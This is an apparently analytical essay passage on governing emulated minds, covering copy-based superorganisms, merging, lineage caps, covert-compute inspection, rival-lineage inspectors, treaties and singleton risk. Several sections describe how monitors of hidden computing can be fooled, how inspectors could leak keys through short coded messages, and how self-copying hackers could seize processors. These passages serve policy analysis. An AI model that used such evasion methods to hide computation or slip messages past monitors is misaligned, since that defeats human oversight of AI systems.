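A government could forbid all this, but Shulman thinks such a ban, like a minimum wage, would be threatened by competition from countries that grow faster without one. If two economies started at the same size, and one doubled every month while the other doubled every two months, the first would be 64 times as large as the second after a year. Countries with such rules might drop them to keep up. Shulman therefore expects superorganisms to predominate unless a singleton controls the competition. Bostrom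 writes in *What is a Singleton?* that a singleton could work like a liberal democracy rather than a tyranny, with inhabitants who pursue very different goals.

Superorganisms might also win wars that other societies would never start. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely but loses 90% of its own population to retaliation.

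Suppose two powers have 100 million inhabitants each, and one can conquer the other but would lose 90 million of its own. For people who want to live, attacking is a terrible idea. Someone who values her present life at one and death at zero would accept the risk only if victory made the survivors' lives more than ten times as good. A superorganism considers only what it can rebuild. After the attack it has 10 million members left, but it also has its members' saved states and the territory of both powers. If it can double its numbers every month, it returns to 100 million in a little over three months and reaches 200 million a month later. Shulman compares the loss to the deletions and replacements of an ordinary working day.

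The example assumes that the attacker's archives and chip factories survive, so a defender could restore deterrence by targeting those instead of the population. It also assumes that the attack leaves something to capture. Weapons that completely destroy a country would presumably destroy its computers, although Bostrom and Shulman note that hackers could replace a digital population and leave the hardware intact. Finally, it assumes that no third power would intervene, since one with a population of 100 million would outnumber the survivors ten to one.

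Whether a group would attack also depends on its aims. Members might accept deletion to guard a temple or prevent war, and such a group would have little use for a second country. Even a group that wanted only to grow should not attack if it thought the war more likely than not to destroy it, since winning would only double what it has. The example does show that threatening a superorganism's members is useless, and that its enemies would have to threaten something it could not restore.

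### Hanson's objections

Hanson replied in a post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, in which he identifies two arguments in the paper. The first is a general argument that evolution should favour ever larger groups with shared values, because coordination brings huge gains and shared values help groups coordinate and are easy to achieve. The second is that emulations have particularly easy ways to share values.

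Hanson counters the general argument by arguing that smaller units agree more than larger ones, in both biology and human organisations. The parts of one brain agree more than the members of a family do, and members of a team agree more than citizens of a nation. This suggests that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. They may also be less useful than Shulman supposes, since people with identical values can still coordinate badly. Even if more sharing would be beneficial, Hanson says, this would imply only that groups should be somewhat larger than they are now, not that one should cover the world.

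He also suspects Shulman of picturing values as a small file that a large mind can easily store in each of its parts. Values may not be so separable from the rest of a mind. As different parts adapt to local conditions, their values may shift, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. This is a good objection to predictions about minds in general, but it is weaker against fresh copies of an emulation, because copying the entire mind also copies its values, even if no one knows where they are.

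The difficulty returns when copies specialise. Hanson argues that a group will innovate much less if every worker is a brief copy of one central mind. Copies that adapt to different jobs can't easily merge what they have learned, and the version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Shulman's extra snapshots partly solve this, since a group could keep one saved state for surgery and another for tax law. But the surgeon and the tax lawyer would then have had different experiences, so the group would have to test the loyalty of both, which is the expense Hanson warned about. Complete loyalty therefore looks most practical in jobs that need little learning, such as guarding a door.

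Hanson argues that using testing and selection to make people even more loyal would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility, because genes and culture have been shaping humans for loyal teams for a very long time. This is a guess, but experiments could test it.

Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade could deliver most of the gains more easily. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land yielded too little, without having to love their competitors. Emulations could agree on a copy's terms in advance, as Hanson's lawyer does, including that the copy would end when it could no longer pay. This would select for people who accept such deals peacefully, but it would take much less selection than producing devotion to a superorganism. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from other lineages, so extending those rights to copies of the same person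 would add little expense.

Hanson and Shulman both expect copies to be deleted on a huge scale (in Hanson's book, short-lived copies do most of the work), but they disagree about whether this requires devoted copies or only a contract. A contract is enough if somebody will enforce it against a copy who changes her mind at the last minute. If the law lets her refuse, as it should, contracts become much less reliable. Suppose each copy works for an hour, which costs $1.14 to run, and each refusal costs the employer the $2,500 storage fund. If one copy in 100 refuses, refusals add an average of $25 to the cost of each hour's work. If one in 10,000 refuses, they add 25 cents. Employers would therefore look for lineages that almost never refuse, which are close to being superorganisms, and the reluctant copies that the right to refuse was meant to protect would be out of work.

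Hanson later conceded that, because training has some efficient scale, everyone who does a certain range of tasks may be a copy of the same trained emulation, and that such workers will find it a bit easier to coordinate. He saw no reason to expect much more than that on larger scales. A reader of the post objected to the emphasis on *shared* values, since a group whose members all think the individual is paramount gains nothing from agreeing about it.

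Shulman's claims about fresh workers, loyalty in simple jobs and price-fixing within a trade hold up fairly well. His claim that superorganisms would dominate the entire market does not hold up without evidence that a group can be both loyal and good at many different jobs. It seems more likely that large lineages would each control a trade or two. Hanson does little to answer the war example, which he quotes only to illustrate the gains from coordination. Contracts don't help much in that case, because no court has authority over the two powers.

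### Minds that merge

Hanson's point about innovation would be much weaker if copies could pool what they learn. *What fully automated firms will look like* predicts that companies of AI copies will share the tacit knowledge of millions of workers until the firm looks like one intelligence from the outside. Emulated brains have no built-in way to share knowledge like this, but Sotala and Valpola (2012) discuss how to add one in *Coalescing Minds*.

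Linking two living brains would take millions of tiny connectors. But if one computer is running both Albert and Bob, linking a neuron of Albert's to a neuron of Bob's may be essentially the same as linking two of Albert's. The links would be useless until both sides had learned to interpret them. Sotala and Valpola expect a brain to need months or years to integrate an artificial extension of its cortex. Emulations might need as much time as they experience it, but at 1,000 times human speed they would experience a year in less than nine hours. Bea and Cleo would probably be easier to join than Albert and Bob, because their brains matched neuron for neuron on Monday.

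Merging is another way to form a group mind, but it relies on people who are willing to lose their separate identities. Sotala and Valpola think such people could come to dominate if merged minds are more productive, because even a 0.1% difference in skill can decide which uploads employers copy.

Two minds with different goals might also merge to form an alliance. Sotala and Valpola imagine one mind that wants to promote Finland's economic interests and another that wants to promote Sweden's. The combined mind would pursue both goals, and neither party could later betray the other, which a treaty between superorganisms could not guarantee.

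Some of the obstacles are familiar from politics. Two communists might merge and then discover that one was a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy could create a flawed mind to join a group and damage it. Merging can also expose other people's secrets. Bea and Cleo remember everything Ada's patients told her before the scan, so a stranger who merged with either of them would learn it too.

Sotala and Valpola ask whether a merged mind must keep its predecessors' contracts, and whether forcing someone to merge would be murder. Company law suggests that the merged mind must keep the contracts, because a company formed by a merger normally takes on the debts of both original companies. Bea should therefore consider Cleo's $300,000 debt before agreeing to merge. If nobody could separate again after a forced merger, it should count as killing, for the same reasons as deleting a copy against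 its will. Legislators might ban merging altogether, but Sotala and Valpola doubt that a ban would work if merging had large advantages and the ban was hard to enforce.

### The dictator's guards and the honest clerk

Shulman's paper describes a government that could copy a few saved states billions of times to staff its army, police and bureaucracy, replacing each copy before its opinions changed. It could have one official for every resident. In the free-copying example, 100 million watchers would cost $1 trillion a year, half the economy's output. Watching each resident for a randomly chosen 1% of the time would cost only $10 billion a year.

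Dictators have always depended on people who might stop obeying. Soldiers refuse to shoot, generals want to take power, and eventually the dictator dies. An emulated guard who starts every shift from the same loyal saved state removes the first two risks, and emulating the dictator might remove the third. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a similar approach in which leaders could give an AI the goal of enforcing a constitution, store copies of it in several places, and reload the original to check on what came later.

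The same method could protect a good constitution. An official who exists for one shift can't spend a bribe and has no career to worry about. But she may still favour her own lineage, and Hanson expects such nepotism to be a worse problem for emulations than family nepotism is for humans. She also remembers none of yesterday's cases, so she needs notes, and whoever writes them can mislead her every morning. She would also never change her mind about the law, so a clerk saved in 1850 who was faithful to the American law of the time would still be returning escaped slaves to their owners.

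### Limits on one lineage's power

A **cap** could limit the share of an army, police force or industry that comes from one lineage. With a cap of 1%, an employer needs at least 100 lineages. If each lineage is a tenth of a percent less productive than the one above it, the hundredth is about 10% worse than the best, and the average loss is about 5%. Training costs also rise, from $1 to $100 per worker in the earlier example of a million lawyers, which is still affordable. A looser cap would do for most industries, because a cartel there could overcharge customers but couldn't arrest people.

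An employer could get round a cap on headcount by running one lineage much faster than the others, so the cap should apply to computing time. It should also apply separately to senior posts and to control of weapons, because 1% of an army is enough to control it if that 1% includes all the generals. Merged minds should count towards the limit of every lineage they came from. Groups that share a cause but not an ancestor are harder to deal with, since a movement could scan a hundred believers and fill the army with their copies without breaking the rule. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that a group spread over several countries may survive whatever any one country does.

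A **ban on hiring for planned deletion** would remove much of a superorganism's commercial advantage. Employers would have to store each copy or keep it running. An office with 1,000 desks and one-hour jobs would produce 8.76 million retired copies a year. Funding their storage would cost about $22 billion, while running the desks would cost $10 million. Employers would stop using one-hour workers, but a copy that worked for a year would cost only 25% more. Unlike a right to refuse, this rule would not favour devoted lineages, because the employer pays for storage whether or not the copy minds deletion.

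The ban would give up the savings from short-lived copies, and it would annoy people who sincerely regard ending a copy as like forgetting an afternoon. A host might also try to evade it by registering one emulation and restoring her every hour to her nine o'clock state, so the law would have to count restoring her as deletion. Other employers would send short jobs abroad. The ban would also do little to restrain a dictator, who could exempt the palace guard.

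**Mixing lineages in public office** protects better against a coup. Suppose each saved state has a 2% chance of hiding some disloyalty that the tests missed. If the whole army comes from one lineage, there is a 2% chance that all of it is disloyal. With ten equal lineages, the chance that six or more are disloyal is about one in 80 million, if the risks are independent. However, the chance that at least one lineage is disloyal rises to 18%, so the government must prepare for a mutiny by a tenth of its soldiers. Mixed forces would also be slower to agree and more expensive to train.

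The risks would not be independent if one minister picked all ten lineages. Shulman discussed the same problem for automated police and armies in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He noted that election supervisors generally come from both parties, because people don't trust supervisors from only one side. He wants rival factions to audit the machines together and a large majority to approve the machines' motives. He also wants the machines to refuse illegal orders and resist illegal attempts to reprogram them. For emulated soldiers, rival parties could each choose some of the lineages, much like the mixed lineages that Shulman's paper suggests for teams that inspect rival states.

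The loyalty of an army of emulations depends on who controls its saved states, because a general whose soldiers refuse to attack parliament could try to load different ones. Several institutions should therefore hold the archive of saved states, and starting a new company of troops should require keys from more than one of them. That would slow mobilisation in a real emergency, so the keyholders would need to agree beforehand on a reserve that commanders could start on their own but that is too small to take the capital.

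## Enforcing the rules: computer security, inspection and treaties

Splitting the keys to an army's saved states achieves little if the general keeps a second archive on a computer that the other keyholders don't know about. Most rules about emulations share this weakness. A host can escape a copying quota, a minimum wage or a ban on editing by running emulations on a machine hidden from officials. Bostrom and Shulman point out that once most people live and work inside computers, ordinary laws on workplace safety or drugs will have to apply there too. They also suggest that regulators may need to monitor private thought, since a powerful enough mind could imagine people in enough detail to make them conscious, and then abuse them. Human novelists don't seem to make their characters conscious by imagining them, so this risk is a poor reason to monitor an ordinary emulation's thoughts.

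### If computing power is easy to steal

Eckersley and Sandberg argued that the danger from emulation depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation is comparatively safe if owners can generally keep control of their processors, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if processing time is easy to steal.

Theft matters so much because an emulated hacker could use stolen computers to run more copies of itself. Suppose a hacker steals enough processors each week to run one more copy, and every copy does the same. After 20 weeks there would be more than a million hackers. If each copy needs 20,000 processors, however, the hackers would need about 41 million after 11 weeks, more than the estimated world stock at the end of 2026, and someone would notice the thefts long before then. The danger is greater if emulation arrives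 when each mind needs little hardware, which fits Eckersley and Sandberg's preference for early emulation.

Attackers could also delete or alter the emulations already running on a machine. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if many minds depend on the same software, one flaw could expose them all, so much of the expected damage might come from rare but enormous attacks. Threats of retaliation would deter few attackers if victims couldn't tell who was responsible.

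Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on openness also depends on how secure computers can be. If computers can be secure, publishing emulation methods and code makes the technology safer, presumably because outsiders can check the code and no single group has a monopoly. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, publication may be more dangerous, since anyone who stole processors could run the published code on them. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively expected defenders to do well enough to justify open research and free software.

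Two results from November 2026 bear on the related problem of finding computing that operators hide from inspectors. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one AI chip and fitted a detector to recordings of permitted work. The detector caught all 188 episodes in which the chip secretly switched between permitted work and training an AI model, typically within three seconds. But an operator who trains a model while the inspectors are making their recordings can cause the detector to miss later hidden training without raising any alarm.

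A simple power meter does worse. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that an operator who varied the energy used by each operation could hide work equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity. The strictest extra checks they considered, which include rerunning the declared work, reduced the most an operator could hide to about 6%. So the balance between attack and defence depends partly on how much access inspectors get, which governments can influence.

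### An inspector who forgets

Hosts have good reasons to refuse access, because their machines hold trade secrets, private conversations and minds that a dishonest inspector could copy. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector with full access to a machine, which would report only whether a crime is taking place and then discard its memories of the search. Its source code could be open, so anyone could check how it works.

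A court might load a saved emulation of an inspector onto the host's machine, disconnect the machine from the network, and allow the inspector to report only a single yes or no. An answer that short can't reveal a client list. The host could then watch the court erase the inspector.

An emulated inspector would forget what it saw by reverting to an earlier saved state, which deletes the version that made the search. A law requiring hosts and officials to store every retired copy would preserve the secrets the inspector was supposed to forget. Legislators would have to exempt inspectors who consented to deletion, or inspections would have to use an AI that nobody considers a person. An AI also suits the open-source idea better, because publishing the program that runs an emulation would reveal very little about the emulation's loyalties.

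An inspector who has forgotten everything about the search is not much use as a witness at a trial, so a "yes" should only authorise the court to freeze the machine and send a second inspector. If the authority searches a million machines a day and inspectors wrongly report a crime once in 10,000 searches, it will falsely accuse 100 hosts a day. Requiring a second "yes" would cut this to one host every 100 days, provided the two inspectors make independent mistakes. Copies of the same inspector would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second inspector should come from a different lineage or design.

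Encryption is a harder problem, and Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that it may make some things easier to hide. An encrypted saved state looks like random data. The law can probably tolerate this, because a stored emulation feels nothing until somebody runs it. Computing on data that stay encrypted throughout is possible but very slow. If the encryption multiplied the work by 1,000, a single emulation would need 20 million processors.

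Some processors can keep data readable only inside the chip, so that even the machine's owner can't see them. Sandberg wanted encryption to protect emulations from their hosts, but a kidnapper could use the same feature to hide a captive from the police. One compromise would be to let each emulation hold its own key, but license large computers only if an inspector gets access to the protected area before any mind starts running there.

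*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system for today's data centres. It would put taps on every wire that carries information between a group of AI computers and the outside world. The taps record a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal their contents. An auditor can later demand the data behind a fingerprint, and the operator must send them to a facility that checks them without exposing them. A separate device removes hidden signals, such as messages coded in the timing of the traffic. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

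This would make it harder to profit from captive accountants, because their work has to leave the building. It would do much less to protect someone whose captor simply enjoys hurting them, since that captor doesn't need to send anything out.

### What a register of computers can find

Inspectors need to know where the computers are. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) describe a register of each AI chip's owner and location. Owners would update it at every sale. A second register would list data centres, perhaps all those that use more than one megawatt, roughly the power used by 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They rate both registers as highly feasible within a year.

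Criminals would not register, so officials would also have to search for unregistered sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can be before searchers miss it. The table adds how many emulations each site could run at human speed if each emulation needed 20,000 chips, and if each needed two. At $1 an hour per chip, two chips would cost about $17,500 a year, not far above the $10,000 running cost in the earlier wage example.

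| H100-equivalent chips | What shows from outside | Emulations at 20,000 chips each | Emulations at 2 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | power use and cooling that are difficult to conceal | 5 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | a very large cooling plant for the size of the building | 0 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 0 | 500 |
| 100 | nothing distinctive, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 0 | 50 |

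Satellites can usually find sites with 10,000 chips or more, so the first emulations would be fairly easy to locate. Once minds became cheap enough to copy in large numbers, a captor could keep 50 of them in a shipping container. Sites of any size are harder to find when someone deliberately hides them, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips they count, about a million may have no traceable owner. If each were as powerful as an H100, they could run about 50 emulations today. The analysis also leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, which could matter a lot if emulations needed less hardware.

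New chips are easier to track than old ones. One company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, three make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration makes it feasible to follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building. Old chips wear out or become obsolete, so a register started well before emulations became cheap would eventually cover most of the useful hardware, which is a good reason to start early.

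Sensors in a registered building could help to estimate how many emulations were running, but they couldn't show how the host was treating them. An emulated accountant runs on the same program whether it is willing or terrified, and may draw about the same power. Rerunning declared work is one of the best checks on hidden computing, but unlike with ordinary software, inspectors who reran an emulation's working day would have to start another copy and make it live through that day.

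*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends six largely independent kinds of evidence. The three technical kinds are security features inside chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews, and spying. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and much of the technical equipment doesn't exist yet. Whistleblowing schemes could start sooner, but a data centre staffed by one devoted lineage might never produce a whistleblower. A licence for a large site could therefore require staff from several lineages.

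### Countries that refuse to join

A country that allows unlimited copying may grow faster than those that forbid it. Others might then abandon their rules to keep up or to stop their hosts from moving away.

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, describes a similar competition over company law. American states compete for registration fees, and a company can choose the state whose law it prefers. LoPucki argues that if companies prefer no rules and can choose who regulates them, they will end up with "no meaningful regulation at all". As a test, LoPucki registered a Delaware corporation with no board of directors, managed by another company. LoPucki was writing about companies run by algorithms, but Yampolskiy notes that an uploaded mind could control a company in the same way.

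Copying makes such a company hard to stop. If it has copies in three jurisdictions, one court can dissolve the first and another can seize the second's assets, but the third can keep operating and copy itself again. The same is true of pirated emulations, because police who rescue a captive in one country do nothing for its copies elsewhere. LoPucki also imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90% likely to ban these companies. If a company has a copy in each, one will survive on average. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Reducing that chance below 10% would require each jurisdiction to be about 99% likely to adopt the ban.

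The comparison with companies overstates how easily emulations could move, at least at first. A company can move with little more than paperwork, but a country that wanted to shelter emulations would need power stations, as well as chips that only a handful of suppliers sell. Other countries could refuse to sell it chips or to buy its emulations' work. That pressure would weaken as each mind came to need less hardware. Chomanski's competition between authorities would also favour hosts if hosts, rather than emulations, chose the country.

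### Inspectors from rival lineages

Shulman proposed a way for countries that don't trust each other to inspect each other. Suppose two countries, each with a government staffed by copies of a single lineage, want to ban a dangerous technology. They form inspection teams with copies from both lineages. Each team runs inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering, and every member can see everything the team sees. The teams observe and test citizens of both countries for violations, and each member has its own way to alert the world. Messages must be public and too short to hide a code. The teams regularly revert to earlier saved states, so neither side needs to fear that inspectors will remember its military secrets.

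The main attraction is that each state has to trust only its own inspectors. Bostrom and Shulman also consider "treaty bots", AI systems that two rivals build together to enforce an agreement. One side might hide a flaw that the other couldn't find, so they suggest letting the less skilled side design the system and the more skilled side check it. This fails if the less skilled side can't build anything good enough. The program that houses Shulman's teams could also contain a hidden flaw, even if the inspectors inside were completely loyal.

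Short messages could still leak information. A team that publishes one of four words each day sends two bits a day, enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key in 128 days. A disloyal member could use the date to work out which part of the key to send, even if it forgot everything overnight. But it would have to give a false report about three days in four, and its colleagues would notice. False alarms are a more likely form of abuse, because a state that wanted an excuse for war could tell its own inspectors to raise one. An alarm should therefore bring in a fresh team before it leads to any punishment.

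Teams that forget would also miss slow changes, such as a warehouse filling with chips over a year, unless they kept records that every member signed. The scheme needs inspectors who don't mind being reset, so a country that banned hiring emulations for jobs that end in their planned deletion would have to make an exception for them.

Shulman thinks that scaling up these teams could join many superorganisms into a global singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom says that a singleton could prevent any threat to its supremacy and exert effective control over major features of its domain. Teams that only report violations don't have those powers, but they would start to acquire them if they could also seize computers, command soldiers and stay in a country that wanted them to leave. Each step might look like a modest improvement in enforcement, so a singleton could form without anyone voting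 for a world government.

### One world authority or a treaty?

Bostrom argues that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve. A singleton could close every haven for unlimited copying. It could also end the competition that forces lineages to accept risky edits, and Shulman thinks emulations would probably try to form one for that reason. They would have to form it before colonists spread too far into space to control. A treaty between separate states would also have to cover space, because Bostrom and Shulman expect a society with access to resources there to outgrow the rest.

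The greatest danger is a permanent tyranny. Shulman warns that the same methods could enforce a liberal constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism", since a team that can search every computer for captives can also search for dissidents. Foreign armies have overthrown some tyrants, and refugees have escaped from many others, but a world government would have no foreign enemies and its subjects would have nowhere to go. Even a well-meaning world government could make a lasting mistake. If it wrongly decided that emulations feel nothing, there would be no other country to show that they could be treated better.

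Separate states keep those safeguards, but their treaty has to last. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if digital minds had wars and revolutions as often in their own sped-up time as humans have had in the past, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. Suppose a treaty has a 1% chance of collapsing in each year that its signatories experience. If they run at human speed, the treaty has a 37% chance of lasting a century. If they run at 1,000 times human speed, it has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a calendar year. Politics might not speed up that much, especially if treaty decisions required human approval, but a treaty among fast minds would have to be far more stable than any in history.

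Treaties are also safer when they have many members of similar size. Suppose ten equal economies double every two months, and one of them starts copying illegally and doubles every month. The cheat would need a little over six months to match the other nine combined, which gives inspectors some time to find it. With only two members, the cheat would be ahead immediately.

A treaty with joint inspection seems better to try first than a singleton. If the treaty proves too weak, its members can still give a common authority more power, while people living under a bad singleton may have no way to undo it. This argument fails if the treaty collapses so fast that one cheat conquers everyone else, because that would create a singleton nobody else had agreed to. The members would therefore need to agree in advance how to respond to cheating. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties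 to approve any enforcement action, which would also make it harder for one member to use the inspectors as its own police.

### How earlier bans have fared

The ban on human reproductive cloning is the most encouraging precedent. Since Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, dozens of countries have outlawed the cloning of people, and nobody has shown that a cloned baby exists. The United Nations called for a ban in 2005, but its declaration isn't binding and 34 countries voted against it. Cloning was also easy to give up because it was dangerous and few people wanted it. A cloned worker would take two decades to grow up, while an emulation could start earning on its first day. Wide agreement against editing the genes of human embryos didn't stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui from doing it, and the world found out in 2018, after the first babies had been born.

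Bans on technologies that bring power have worked less well without inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly expanding a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Nuclear treaties have a better record, partly because enriching uranium takes large plants that inspectors can find. Emulation would at first need large facilities too, but later it would be easier to hide, as biological weapons are.

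The campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is closer to what Shulman has in mind. Britain banned its own trade in 1807, and from 1817 it signed treaties that let navies search each other's ships and set up courts with judges from both countries. The Royal Navy freed about 150,000 people, but slavers still carried off around three million. The United States refused to let the British search American ships, so many slavers flew the American flag. It agreed to searches in 1862, and the trade ended within a few years.
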